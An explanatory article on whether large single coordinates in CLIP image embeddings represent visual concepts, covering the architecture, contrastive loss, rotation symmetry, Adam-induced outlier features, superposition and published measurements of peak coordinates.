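# Large single-dimension values in CLIP image embeddings and whether they stand for visual concepts

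## What the numbers in a CLIP image embedding are

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network takes an image, the other takes text, and each outputs an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves the embedding of an image towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

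In many image embeddings, a few of the numbers are far larger in magnitude than the rest, and sometimes a single large negative number stands out. Whether any single number in CLIP stands for a visual concept that a person could name, so that position 300 might mean "dog" or "outdoors", is an empirical question. The question is hard to state precisely, partly because researchers use "dimension" for three different things and "sparse" for two.

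### From pixels to an embedding

Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional image encoders and three vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. The CLIP model ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches, each 32 pixels on a side. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. A fiftieth token, the class token, does not come from a patch and starts out the same for every image.

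The 50 tokens then go through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. In the MLP step (for multilayer perceptron) the network handles each token separately: it maps the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each of the 3,072, and maps the result back to 768. Both steps add their output to the token instead of replacing it:

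$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) gives the numbers within a token a standard mean and spread. A token has 768 numbers from the first layer to the last.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token, normalises it again, and multiplies it by a learned matrix with 768 rows and 512 columns to produce a vector of 512 numbers. Dividing this vector by its length gives the embedding, whose squared entries add up to 1. Some earlier contrastive models had a nonlinear function in the final projection. Radford and colleagues left it out, having noticed no difference in training efficiency, so each number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the normalised class token, divided by the vector's length.

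In the convolutional encoders, which are variants of the ResNet architecture, layers of learned filters reduce the image to a coarse grid of vectors. An attention-pooling layer then merges the grid into one vector. It uses the average over the grid as the query, and the attention weights determine how much each position contributes. A linear map and division by length follow, as before. The embedding has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101, 768 in ViT-L/14, and 1,024 in ResNet-50.

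### What CLIP does with the numbers

CLIP compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

In training, CLIP receives a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, with *N* = 32,768. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image *i*, $y_i$ for that of its caption, and $\tau$ for a learned number called the temperature. The contrastive loss is

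$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image *i* among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption *i*. The temperature in the trained model is 1/100, so a caption whose cosine similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability.

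A trained CLIP can classify images without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means in this literature. One embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, takes the cosine of each sentence embedding with the image embedding, divides by the temperature and converts the scores into probabilities. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The sentence embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier on the image embedding. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write this classifier as a matrix with one row per class and one column per position in the embedding. The number at position *j* of the image embedding affects a class's score only through its product with the number at position *j* of that class's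 sentence embedding.

CLIP places images and captions in entirely separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*, where they embedded 5,000 images and captions and found the centres of the two groups 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. They argued that each encoder confines its output to a narrow cone from the moment of random initialisation, and that the loss then keeps the two cones apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, dispute this because a gap also appeared when they started training without one. They attribute the gap to captions holding much less information than images. The question is still open, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says that a mechanistic account of how the gap emerges is lacking.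 The difference between the two centres explains most, but not all, of the mismatch between the image and caption distributions, according to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026).

A number in a CLIP image embedding can be large because the input is an image rather than a text, so a large value doesn't necessarily represent anything specific in the picture. Schrodi and colleagues found that a few positions, whose averages differ greatly between images and texts, cause most of the gap between image and text embeddings.

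### Coordinate, channel and neuron

A "dimension of CLIP" can be any of the following, and the counts differ.

| Term | Where it sits | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | one number in the final embedding | 512 | 768 |
| Channel | one number in a token inside the encoder | 768 | 1,024 |
| Neuron | one unit in an MLP, just after the nonlinearity | 3,072 in each of 12 layers | 4,096 in each of 24 layers |

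Tokens in the smaller model and image embeddings in the larger model both have 768 dimensions. The phrase "dimension 300 of a 768-dimensional CLIP vector" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the model and where in it the vector was measured.

The three also do not correspond by index. The projection matrix sets how much each of the class token's 768 channels contributes to each of the 512 coordinates, so coordinate 300 mixes all the channels, and channel 300 contributes to all the coordinates. Depending on the matrix, one enormous channel value could cause a moderate shift in hundreds of coordinates or a large shift in one.

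The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a special axis for the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out in some such way. Channels in a token and coordinates in the embedding have no nonlinear function of their own. Even the sign of a coordinate is a convention, because flipping the sign of coordinate 300 in both the image encoder and the text encoder leaves every cosine unchanged, so a value of −20 does not indicate absence any more than +20 does.

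### Two meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" can describe two separate properties. Some authors would call an embedding sparse if a few coordinates dominate it, as they would if, before division by length, 511 coordinates were at plus or minus 1 and one was at −20. Others would call a coordinate sparse if it stays near zero for almost all images and moves away from zero for a few. Neuroscientists have separate names for these properties. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, for instance, uses "population sparseness" to describe how a set of units responds to one stimulus and "lifetime sparseness" to describe how one unit responds to a set of stimuli.

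The usual measure of domination within a vector is kurtosis. For a vector *h* with *d* coordinates, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$K(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Because kurtosis raises each value's distance from the mean to the fourth power, a few extreme values can account for nearly all of it. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers, including *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding*, subtract 3 and report the excess, so that a Gaussian scores 0. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant doesn't change its kurtosis, so the result is the same before and after dividing the vector by its length.

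In the example, the squares add up to 511 + 400 = 911 and the mean is close to 0, so the variance is about 911/512, or 1.78. The fourth powers of the deviations average about 311, nearly all of it from the single coordinate at −20. Dividing 311 by 1.78 squared gives a kurtosis of about 98. Without that coordinate, the kurtosis would be 1. The maximum for any vector of 512 numbers is 510. The coordinate at −20 also accounts for 400/911, or 44%, of the squared length. After normalisation, it is −0.66 and each of the others is plus or minus 0.033.

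If that coordinate is −20 for every image in a collection and the other 511 vary independently, each embedding has a kurtosis of 98, but the coordinate can't be used to tell the images apart. It instead raises the average cosine between unrelated images from 0 to 0.44. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between real vectors from the final layer of a CLIP vision transformer, over all pairs of 5,000 images. The two figures are close by coincidence, and the measurement is not evidence that a single coordinate is responsible, since an offset spread evenly over all 512 coordinates could raise the cosine just as much.

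The fixed coordinate can still affect classification, but it does not help CLIP tell images apart. It adds the same amount to the score of "dog" for a photograph of a dog as for a photograph of a car. It biases CLIP towards some classes if the class sentences have different values at that coordinate. If they all have the same value there, the contribution cancels when CLIP turns the scores into probabilities.

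A different coordinate might be 0 for 99% of images and −20 for the other 1%. Its kurtosis across images, instead of across coordinates, is also 98. This large value is informative because it separates one image in a hundred from the rest. Vinje and Gallant's formula, which appears in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning*, gives 0 to a unit that responds equally to everything and values near 1 to a highly selective one. When applied to the absolute value of the response, it gives the constant coordinate 0 and the rare one 0.99.

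Most published figures for CLIP describe one vector at a time. Crabbé and colleagues compute the kurtosis over the coordinates of each embedding and then average over images, following a method that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) introduced for language models in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. This average doesn't show whether the extreme values fall at the same coordinate in every embedding. An average of 98 could come from embeddings that all have −20 at the same coordinate. It could also come from embeddings that each have their extreme value at a different coordinate, in which case the position of that value would give a lot of information about the image.

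### What it takes to match a concept

A coordinate or neuron that corresponds to a concept, say "dog", should meet four requirements. Its value should be high when a dog is present. It should be low when no dog is present. The match should hold for images that played no part in finding it. And altering the value should change what the model does about dogs. ("High" here means far from the unit's usual value in one fixed direction, which for a coordinate may be the negative one.)

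The constant coordinate above meets the requirement about presence for every concept but fails the one about absence. In less extreme cases, a description can also pass one test and fail the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet". A test that uses only the images that activate the neuron, as many studies have done, scores "animal" as highly as "pet", because all three show animals. A test of only whether the neuron is active whenever the concept is present gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores. (The paper calls the first score recall and the second precision, the reverse of what readers who think of the neuron as a detector of the concept will expect.) Intersection over union penalises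 both kinds of error. It is the number of images with both the concept and the activity divided by the number with either. It gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues later tested 18 such measures by making the concept labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Five measures passed, including intersection over union and ordinary correlation. Inspecting only the most activating images failed the test, which is a reason for caution about any study whose evidence is a row of such images.

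A match between a coordinate and a concept needs to be tested on new images because the search covers so many pairs. With 512 coordinates and 1,000 candidate concepts, there are 512,000 possible pairs. If one in a thousand looks good by luck, the search will find about 500 false matches. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ask that a description be evaluated on different images from those used to produce it.

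Intervention is the most demanding requirement. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sort claims about a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) into six levels. A claim at the lowest level requires only that a decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. A claim reaches the fifth level only if changing the feature shifts the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. A coordinate might reliably indicate dogs in new images and still have little effect on which caption CLIP scores highest.

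For the final embedding, "behaviour" can only mean the cosines with texts or other images, and these are affected by the division by length. If the coordinate at −20 in the worked example is set to zero and the embedding is normalised again, all the other coordinates grow by a third, from 0.033 to 0.044. Every score may shift, and accuracy may rise or fall, even though the coordinate had no content. Stronger evidence that a coordinate stands for dogs would be a selective change, in which dog captions no longer score highest on dog photographs and results for the other classes stay roughly the same.

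A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. A model can keep its concepts distinct even when its coordinates are polysemantic, as Shi and colleagues show with two features and two axes. If "dog" has strength *a* along one axis and "car" has strength *b* along the other, each axis is monosemantic. Rotating both features by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, so both now respond to dogs and to cars. Each concept still has its own direction, perpendicular to the other but no longer along an axis, and anyone who knows the angle can recover *a* and *b* exactly.

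## Whether training gives individual coordinates a meaning

A coordinate of the CLIP embedding could come to stand for a concept because the loss rewards this, or as a by-product of something else in training. A short calculation shows that the loss does not reward it.

### Rotating both encoders

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a square matrix for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Multiplying vectors by $Q$ rotates or reflects them and leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. If the same $Q$ multiplies every image embedding $x$ and every text embedding $y$, then

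$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x\cdot y$$

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025) point out this invariance in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*. CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through these dot products, so the rotation changes neither the loss nor any zero-shot prediction. Training could also have produced the rotated model, because both encoders end in a linear map and the two projection matrices can absorb $Q$ without any other change to the model.

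The earlier example vector, with one coordinate at −20 and 511 at plus or minus 1, has a length of about 30.2. A random rotation keeps that length but spreads it over all the axes, so a typical coordinate has a size of 30.2/√512, or 1.33. The largest is usually around 4, and the kurtosis falls from 98 to about 3. Applying the same rotation to both encoders' outputs removes the outlier without changing what the model does. A different rotation, which also leaves the model's behavior unchanged, could align coordinate 300 with the direction that separates dogs from cats.

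The sign flip mentioned earlier is a special case in which $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry of −1 and the other diagonal entries equal to 1. Only agreement between image and text matters, so −0.66 in an image and −0.1 in a caption raise the cosine by 0.066, just as +0.66 and +0.1 would.

In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the same holds for any unconstrained loss that uses only pairwise similarities, which includes most contrastive losses. They consider this an important reason why the coordinates of such models are hard to interpret.

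Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove a converse. If two models with the same number of coordinates give the same cosines between images and texts, and the images are varied enough, a single orthogonal matrix must map one model's embeddings onto the other's. They also compared models that different teams trained separately, including OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. On photographs of pets, these two models' embeddings of the same image had a cosine near zero. After the researchers subtracted each model's average embedding and fitted one orthogonal matrix to the images, the cosine rose to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same matrix also brought the text embeddings much closer together.

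Coordinate 300 of one CLIP model thus has no particular relation to coordinate 300 of another, although the models arrange images and texts in much the same way. The axes could still have meanings within each model. For example, both models could have a dog coordinate, at position 300 in one and 41 in the other, and the raw cosine between their embeddings would still be near zero. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs would then be enough to align the models. Gupta and colleagues compare their rotation with more flexible maps (a general linear map and a small neural network), which cannot show whether reordering and sign flips would be enough or a general rotation is needed.

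### What can single out an axis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the network makes those axes special and so encourages features to line up with them. The paper treats this as a minimal condition for asking whether an axis is interpretable, but having a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that the axis is.

GELU makes the individual neurons in CLIP's MLP layers privileged axes, because rotating the 3,072 values before GELU and rotating them back afterwards gives a different function. The final embedding has no such nonlinearity. In this respect it resembles a word embedding, which Elhage and colleagues give as an example of a space without privileged axes.

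Layer normalisation depends on the axes because it subtracts the average over a token's channels and then multiplies each channel by its own learned factor. In CLIP, however, it acts on the 768 channels of the class token, before the projection matrix mixes them into 512 coordinates. Initialisation doesn't give the coordinates a meaning either, because a matrix of independent Gaussian weights has the same distribution after any rotation and so favours no direction on average.

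That leaves the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which Radford and colleagues used to train CLIP, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's own gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If two parameters have gradients of 10 and 1, gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. Adam's first step is the same length along both, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves straight along the gradient, as gradient descent does. Adam's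 path therefore depends on the axes used to store the weights.

Singh (2026) tested whether training depends on the choice of coordinates in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, using pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models kept behaving identically. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the heads' attention scores were 56% apart. Simply reordering the parameters or flipping their signs does not change Adam's path, so even training with Adam does not give a coordinate's sign a meaning.

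CLIP's two projection matrices, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for texts, have the same kind of symmetry. Before division by length, the score of an image token $h$ and a text token $g$ is $h^\top W_I W_T^\top g$. Multiplying both matrices on the right by the same rotation changes neither this score nor the embeddings' lengths. By Singh's argument, Adam should produce different CLIP models from two starting points that differ by such a rotation, so it could in principle make the 512 coordinate axes special.

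### Experiments with language models

In transformer language models, some channels have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels per token. A typical layer had 20 to 60 channels whose value went above 6 or below −6 at least once in the test text.

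They used kurtosis to decide whether such values need an explanation. If features point in random directions, each feature adds roughly Gaussian values to a token's channels. The sum of these values is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. In the worked example, −20 is 15 times the typical coordinate after rotation, whereas the largest of 512 Gaussian samples is usually only about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. An extreme coordinate is therefore good evidence that something has made its axis special, but not that the cause is a concept.

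Elhage and colleagues then ruled out possible causes of the extreme values. They replaced layer normalisation with a version that skips subtracting the mean and uses one learned scaling factor for all channels. The extreme values remained and were, if anything, more extreme. They also examined whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause. Rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, so the trained model did not need its original axes.

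Elhage and colleagues trained new models with fixed random rotations built in. One model had a single rotation between the axes used to pass token vectors from layer to layer and the axes in which the layers compute. It learned as well as the original. The vectors passed between layers had a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution, but the extreme values reappeared in the axes used for computing. In another model, every step that read from or wrote to the token vectors had a different rotation. This model also learned as well as the original, but the extreme values almost vanished. The layers therefore seem to produce large outliers together, by sharing one set of axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer was the cause because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but they said they had not proved it.

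In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the outliers were not necessary for good performance. They call the result conclusive, but they tested only one small model and leave open exactly how Adam aligns features with axes.

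*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a larger $\epsilon$ reduces outliers in a transformer with 130 million parameters. This fits the explanation that outliers arise because Adam scales each parameter's update separately, since a large $\epsilon$ makes Adam's denominator nearly the same for every parameter. The same paper found fewer outliers with gradient descent than with Adam in a small image classifier, which is some evidence that the effect is not limited to language models. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains less well when the parameters are rotated, but that ResNets are less sensitive to this. CLIP's convolutional encoders may therefore behave differently from its transformers.

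None of these experiments involved CLIP's final embedding, and there is reason to expect a weaker effect there. Many layers read and write a token's channels using the same axes, while only the two projection matrices share the embedding's axes. If outliers need many layers to form, they should form mainly in the channels, and the projection's weights would determine how they are mixed into the embedding's coordinates.

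*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the outlier channels in language models appear to be the same whatever the text, and hypothesises that they are artefacts of the optimiser that don't represent any meaningful feature. This explanation would fit a CLIP coordinate that is large for nearly every image, but not one that is large only for a few related images.

### More concepts than coordinates

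Even a privileged axis can mix concepts, because a network may have more concepts to store than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two numbers and pass the result through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

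Suppose one of the pentagon's five features lies exactly along the horizontal axis. At full strength, that feature gives a horizontal coordinate of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 each, and the other two give −0.81 each. The coordinate therefore depends on all five features, and a large negative value could come from either of two unrelated ones.

Overlaps are much smaller in 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.044, positive or negative. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so an embedding has room for far more than 512 concepts, as long as only a few appear in any one image. A concept with a random direction changes each coordinate by about 4% of the concept's strength, so each coordinate depends slightly on every such concept.

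Random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features, according to a proof by Lecomte and colleagues described in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). The survey also describes toy models in which the most important features each get their own dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. A common concept might therefore have its own direction in CLIP, but without a privileged basis that direction need not be a coordinate axis.

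The argument makes it likely that most coordinates mix several features. How much they mix depends on how many features CLIP has and how often those features occur together, and studying a toy model can't establish either. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their small networks to real ones.

### A contrastive model without the symmetry

If rotation symmetry keeps concepts off the axes, removing it should bring them closer. Wang and colleagues removed it by applying a ReLU to the encoder's output, which makes negative coordinates impossible, and kept the contrastive loss. For example, rotating two images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees would move them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second point is not allowed because it has a negative coordinate. Without negative coordinates, positive and negative products can't cancel in the similarity, so two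 unrelated images can have a similarity of zero only if no coordinate is positive in both.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, each coordinate represents a concept. They assume that images come from hidden classes, that the two images in a training pair come from the same class, and that every class has at least one image that belongs to no other class. With a simplified contrastive loss and one coordinate per class, the best solution is unique except for the order and scale of the coordinates, and each coordinate is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to its class.

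Their experiments used SimCLR, a method that learns from images alone by treating two altered copies of a photograph as a pair. In ordinary SimCLR, almost every coordinate was non-zero for every image, and the images with the highest values at one coordinate could include both deer and aeroplanes. With the ReLU, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a given image, and the images with the highest values at a coordinate mostly showed similar things.

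A test on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, shows the change most clearly. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 2,048 coordinates or on a quarter of them:

| Coordinates used | Ordinary version | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% |

Which quarter of the coordinates one keeps matters a great deal in the non-negative model but little in the ordinary model, as one would expect if the ordinary model's axes lie at arbitrary angles to the information. The benefit was uneven, however. A score for the information unique to each coordinate rose more than eightfold for the top coordinate but hardly changed on average.

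Wang and colleagues extended the method to CLIP only in theory. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Sparse CLIP* and found that the ReLU alone lowered accuracy. The method worked only with many more coordinates, as superposition would predict. Their large ViT-L/14 had 55,296 coordinates instead of the usual 768, with fewer than 1% active for a typical input. Its ImageNet accuracy was 77.1%, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. Images that activated the same coordinate were modestly more similar to each other than images in the dataset as a whole, with an average similarity of 0.549 against 0.485. OpenAI's released CLIP models have neither the ReLU nor the extra coordinates, so nothing in their design forces individual coordinates to represent concepts.

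### How one large coordinate changes a ranking

A coordinate can affect CLIP's results whether or not it has a meaning. Let $a$ be its value in a normalised image embedding and $b$ its value in a normalised text embedding. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of the remaining 511 coordinates, as vectors of length 1. Then

$$x\cdot y = ab + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;(u\cdot v)$$

If $b$ is the same for all texts, an image's scores with different captions differ only in $u\cdot v$, so the coordinate cancels, as in the earlier classification example. But even small differences in $b$ matter. When $a$ is −0.66, a difference of 0.01 in $b$ between two captions shifts their relative scores by 0.0066 through the term $ab$, which nearly doubles the odds of one over the other at CLIP's temperature.

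When CLIP ranks images for one caption, $a$ varies, so the coordinate no longer cancels. If $b$ is −0.3, the large coordinate adds 0.198 to the score of an image with $a$ = −0.66 and 0.12 to the score of an image with $a$ = −0.40. If the other coordinates match the caption equally well in both images, the first image ranks higher unless $u\cdot v$ is above about 0.49. Deleting a coordinate could therefore reorder image search results without changing zero-shot classification accuracy, since classification ranks captions for a single image. An ablation study that reports only accuracy would miss the change in search results.

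Dividing by length also shrinks the other coordinates. In the worked example, the large coordinate has 44% of the squared length, so the other 511 together have a length of √0.56, or 75% of what they would have without it. A gap of 0.05 between two captions' scores shrinks to 0.0375, and the odds between them drop from about 150 to 1 to about 43 to 1. The order stays the same, but CLIP is less confident. Training can offset this with a lower temperature, but because all images share one temperature, this works for all of them only if the coordinate is equally large in every image.

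If two images share the large value, their cosine similarity is 0.44 + 0.56 $(u\cdot u')$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the directions of their other coordinates. Differences in similarity between such pairs are therefore 56% of what they would be using the other coordinates alone.

Theory does not determine the values of $a$ and $b$, how much they vary from image to image and from text to text, or what causes a large coordinate. One could repeat the fixed-rotation experiment on CLIP, with a random rotation between each projection matrix and the output. If Adam aligns the outlier with an axis at that stage, the outlier should appear before the rotation and disappear after it. Even that result would not show what the coordinate means, because Adam could align either a constant offset or a concept with an axis. Distinguishing the two requires looking at which images make the coordinate large.

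## Measurements of very large coordinates in the final embedding

*ANSEL Photobot* (Rivkin, Dudek and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that photographs parties. Very large CLIP coordinates impaired its choice of pictures. For an event such as a birthday party, GPT-3 listed the photographs one would expect to see. For each phrase on the list, the system used CLIP to compare the phrase with every frame of the robot's video and kept the frame with the highest cosine similarity. The CLIP model was a ViT-L/14 that takes 336 by 336 pixel images.

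Coordinates 316 and 440 were much larger than all the others in every text embedding, and coordinates 413 and 644 were much larger in every image embedding. The two text coordinates caused a few frames to score highly with every phrase. Those frames had values far above the average at 316 and 440, while most frames had modest values there. The same frame had the most extreme value at both coordinates, and its quality was extremely poor.

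This effect follows from the ranking formula. When every text embedding has a large value at a coordinate, a frame with an unusually large value of the same sign there scores higher for every phrase, and it may rank above the frame that shows the cake.

Rivkin and colleagues set every coordinate with an absolute value above 0.3 to zero, then normalized the embedding again. If the text values at coordinates 316 and 440 are above this threshold, the rule works because it removes them from the phrases. A frame's values there are then multiplied by zero, even if they are well below 0.3 themselves. They call the method effective but give no figures for it. Ten people compared the robot's collages with those of another video summariser. They preferred the robot's for two of the three events and split evenly on the third, but this tested the whole system.

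One bad frame is weak evidence about what coordinates 316 and 440 respond to in images. They could respond to blur, darkness, the absence of any recognisable object, or something peculiar to that camera. The frame also has no bearing on 413 and 644, the coordinates that are large in images, which Rivkin and colleagues do not interpret. They suspect that other researchers missed the problem because curated collections contain few frames this bad.

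A later paper on ViT-L/14, *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026), suggests the same, although it examines directions rather than single coordinates. It looks for directions, shared by images and texts, that carry no meaning. Few of the images with the strongest values along these directions contained any actual content, and removing the directions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The directions come from the covariance of the embeddings, which describes variation around the average, so the method would miss a value that is the same for every image.

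### Peaks that all images or all texts share

An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I0T*, plotted the average and spread of each of the 512 embedding coordinates in Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to accept longer captions. All images had a large negative value at coordinate 93, about −1/2 after dividing the embedding by its length, and all texts had large positive values at coordinates 134 and 313, about 1/3 each. The spread at these three coordinates was small, and the peaks appeared whatever the image or caption was about.

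The opposite signs have no significance of their own, since the peaks are at different coordinates and a coordinate's sign is only a convention. The size of the peaks matters because a value of −1/2 accounts for a quarter of an image embedding's squared length and adds 0.25 to the cosine between any two images. The two text peaks together account for 22% of a text embedding's squared length.

An and colleagues also work out how far such peaks limit the cosine between an image and its caption. They assume one peak of size $p$ in the image, two of size $q$ in the text at other positions, and equal sizes for all the remaining values within each vector. As the number of coordinates grows, the largest possible cosine approaches

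$$\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-2q^2)}$$

With $p$ = −1/2 and $q$ = 1/3 this is 0.76. At 512 coordinates the full expression gives about 0.81, because the peaks are still multiplied by small non-zero values in the other vector. In both cases, even a perfect match scores below 1. This lowers every score, but CLIP chooses between captions by comparing scores, so a low maximum is not a fault in itself.

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found two of the same coordinates in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They worked with 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and measured the embeddings before division by length. To see how well coordinate *j* tells images from texts, they divided the difference between the two averages by the combined spread:

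$$\text{Sep}(j) = \frac{|m_j - n_j|}{\sqrt{\text{var}_{\text{image}}(j)+\text{var}_{\text{text}}(j)}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average over images and $n_j$ the average over texts. Nine coordinates stood out, and Levi and Gilboa describe them as "tags" for image and text. A linear classifier needed only coordinates 93 and 134 to separate all the images from all the captions. In ViT-L/14, two coordinates were again enough, and 20 had a separability above 1.

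Long-CLIP is fine-tuned from a CLIP model, so it can inherit that model's peaks and their positions. The agreement on coordinates 93 and 134 therefore shows mainly that fine-tuning did not move the peaks, and is not an independent replication. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share indices. But large coordinates seem to be common, since Crabbé and colleagues found high kurtosis in most of the CLIP models that hold up well on altered versions of ImageNet.

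### An offset with a cloud around it

Levi and Gilboa describe the image embeddings as an ellipsoid centred well away from the origin, with the text embeddings forming a similar, separate ellipsoid. The shape is stretched because some coordinates vary much more than others, and tilted relative to the axes because the coordinates are correlated. Almost no embedding lies near the ellipsoid's centre. The distance of image embeddings from their mean was about 7.6 in the model's raw units, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

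The centre of the image embeddings was offset from zero by 0.94 times the typical distance of an embedding from that centre. For texts, the ratio was 1.03. If individual deviations from the centre are unrelated to one another, a ratio of $r$ gives an average cosine similarity of about $r^2/(1+r^2)$ between unrelated inputs. For images this is 0.47, the same figure that Liang and colleagues measured. The average similarity doesn't indicate whether the offset is concentrated or spread out, but in ViT-B/32 most of it came from a few coordinates with averages far from zero.

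Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset is useful. Training treats every caption in a batch except an image's own as wrong, even when several would fit. For a common scene such as a plate of food, an encoder does best by giving moderate scores to many captions. It can do this by placing common scenes close to the average direction, where they are somewhat similar to everything, and unusual scenes further away. This requires an offset because a cloud centred on the origin has no average direction.

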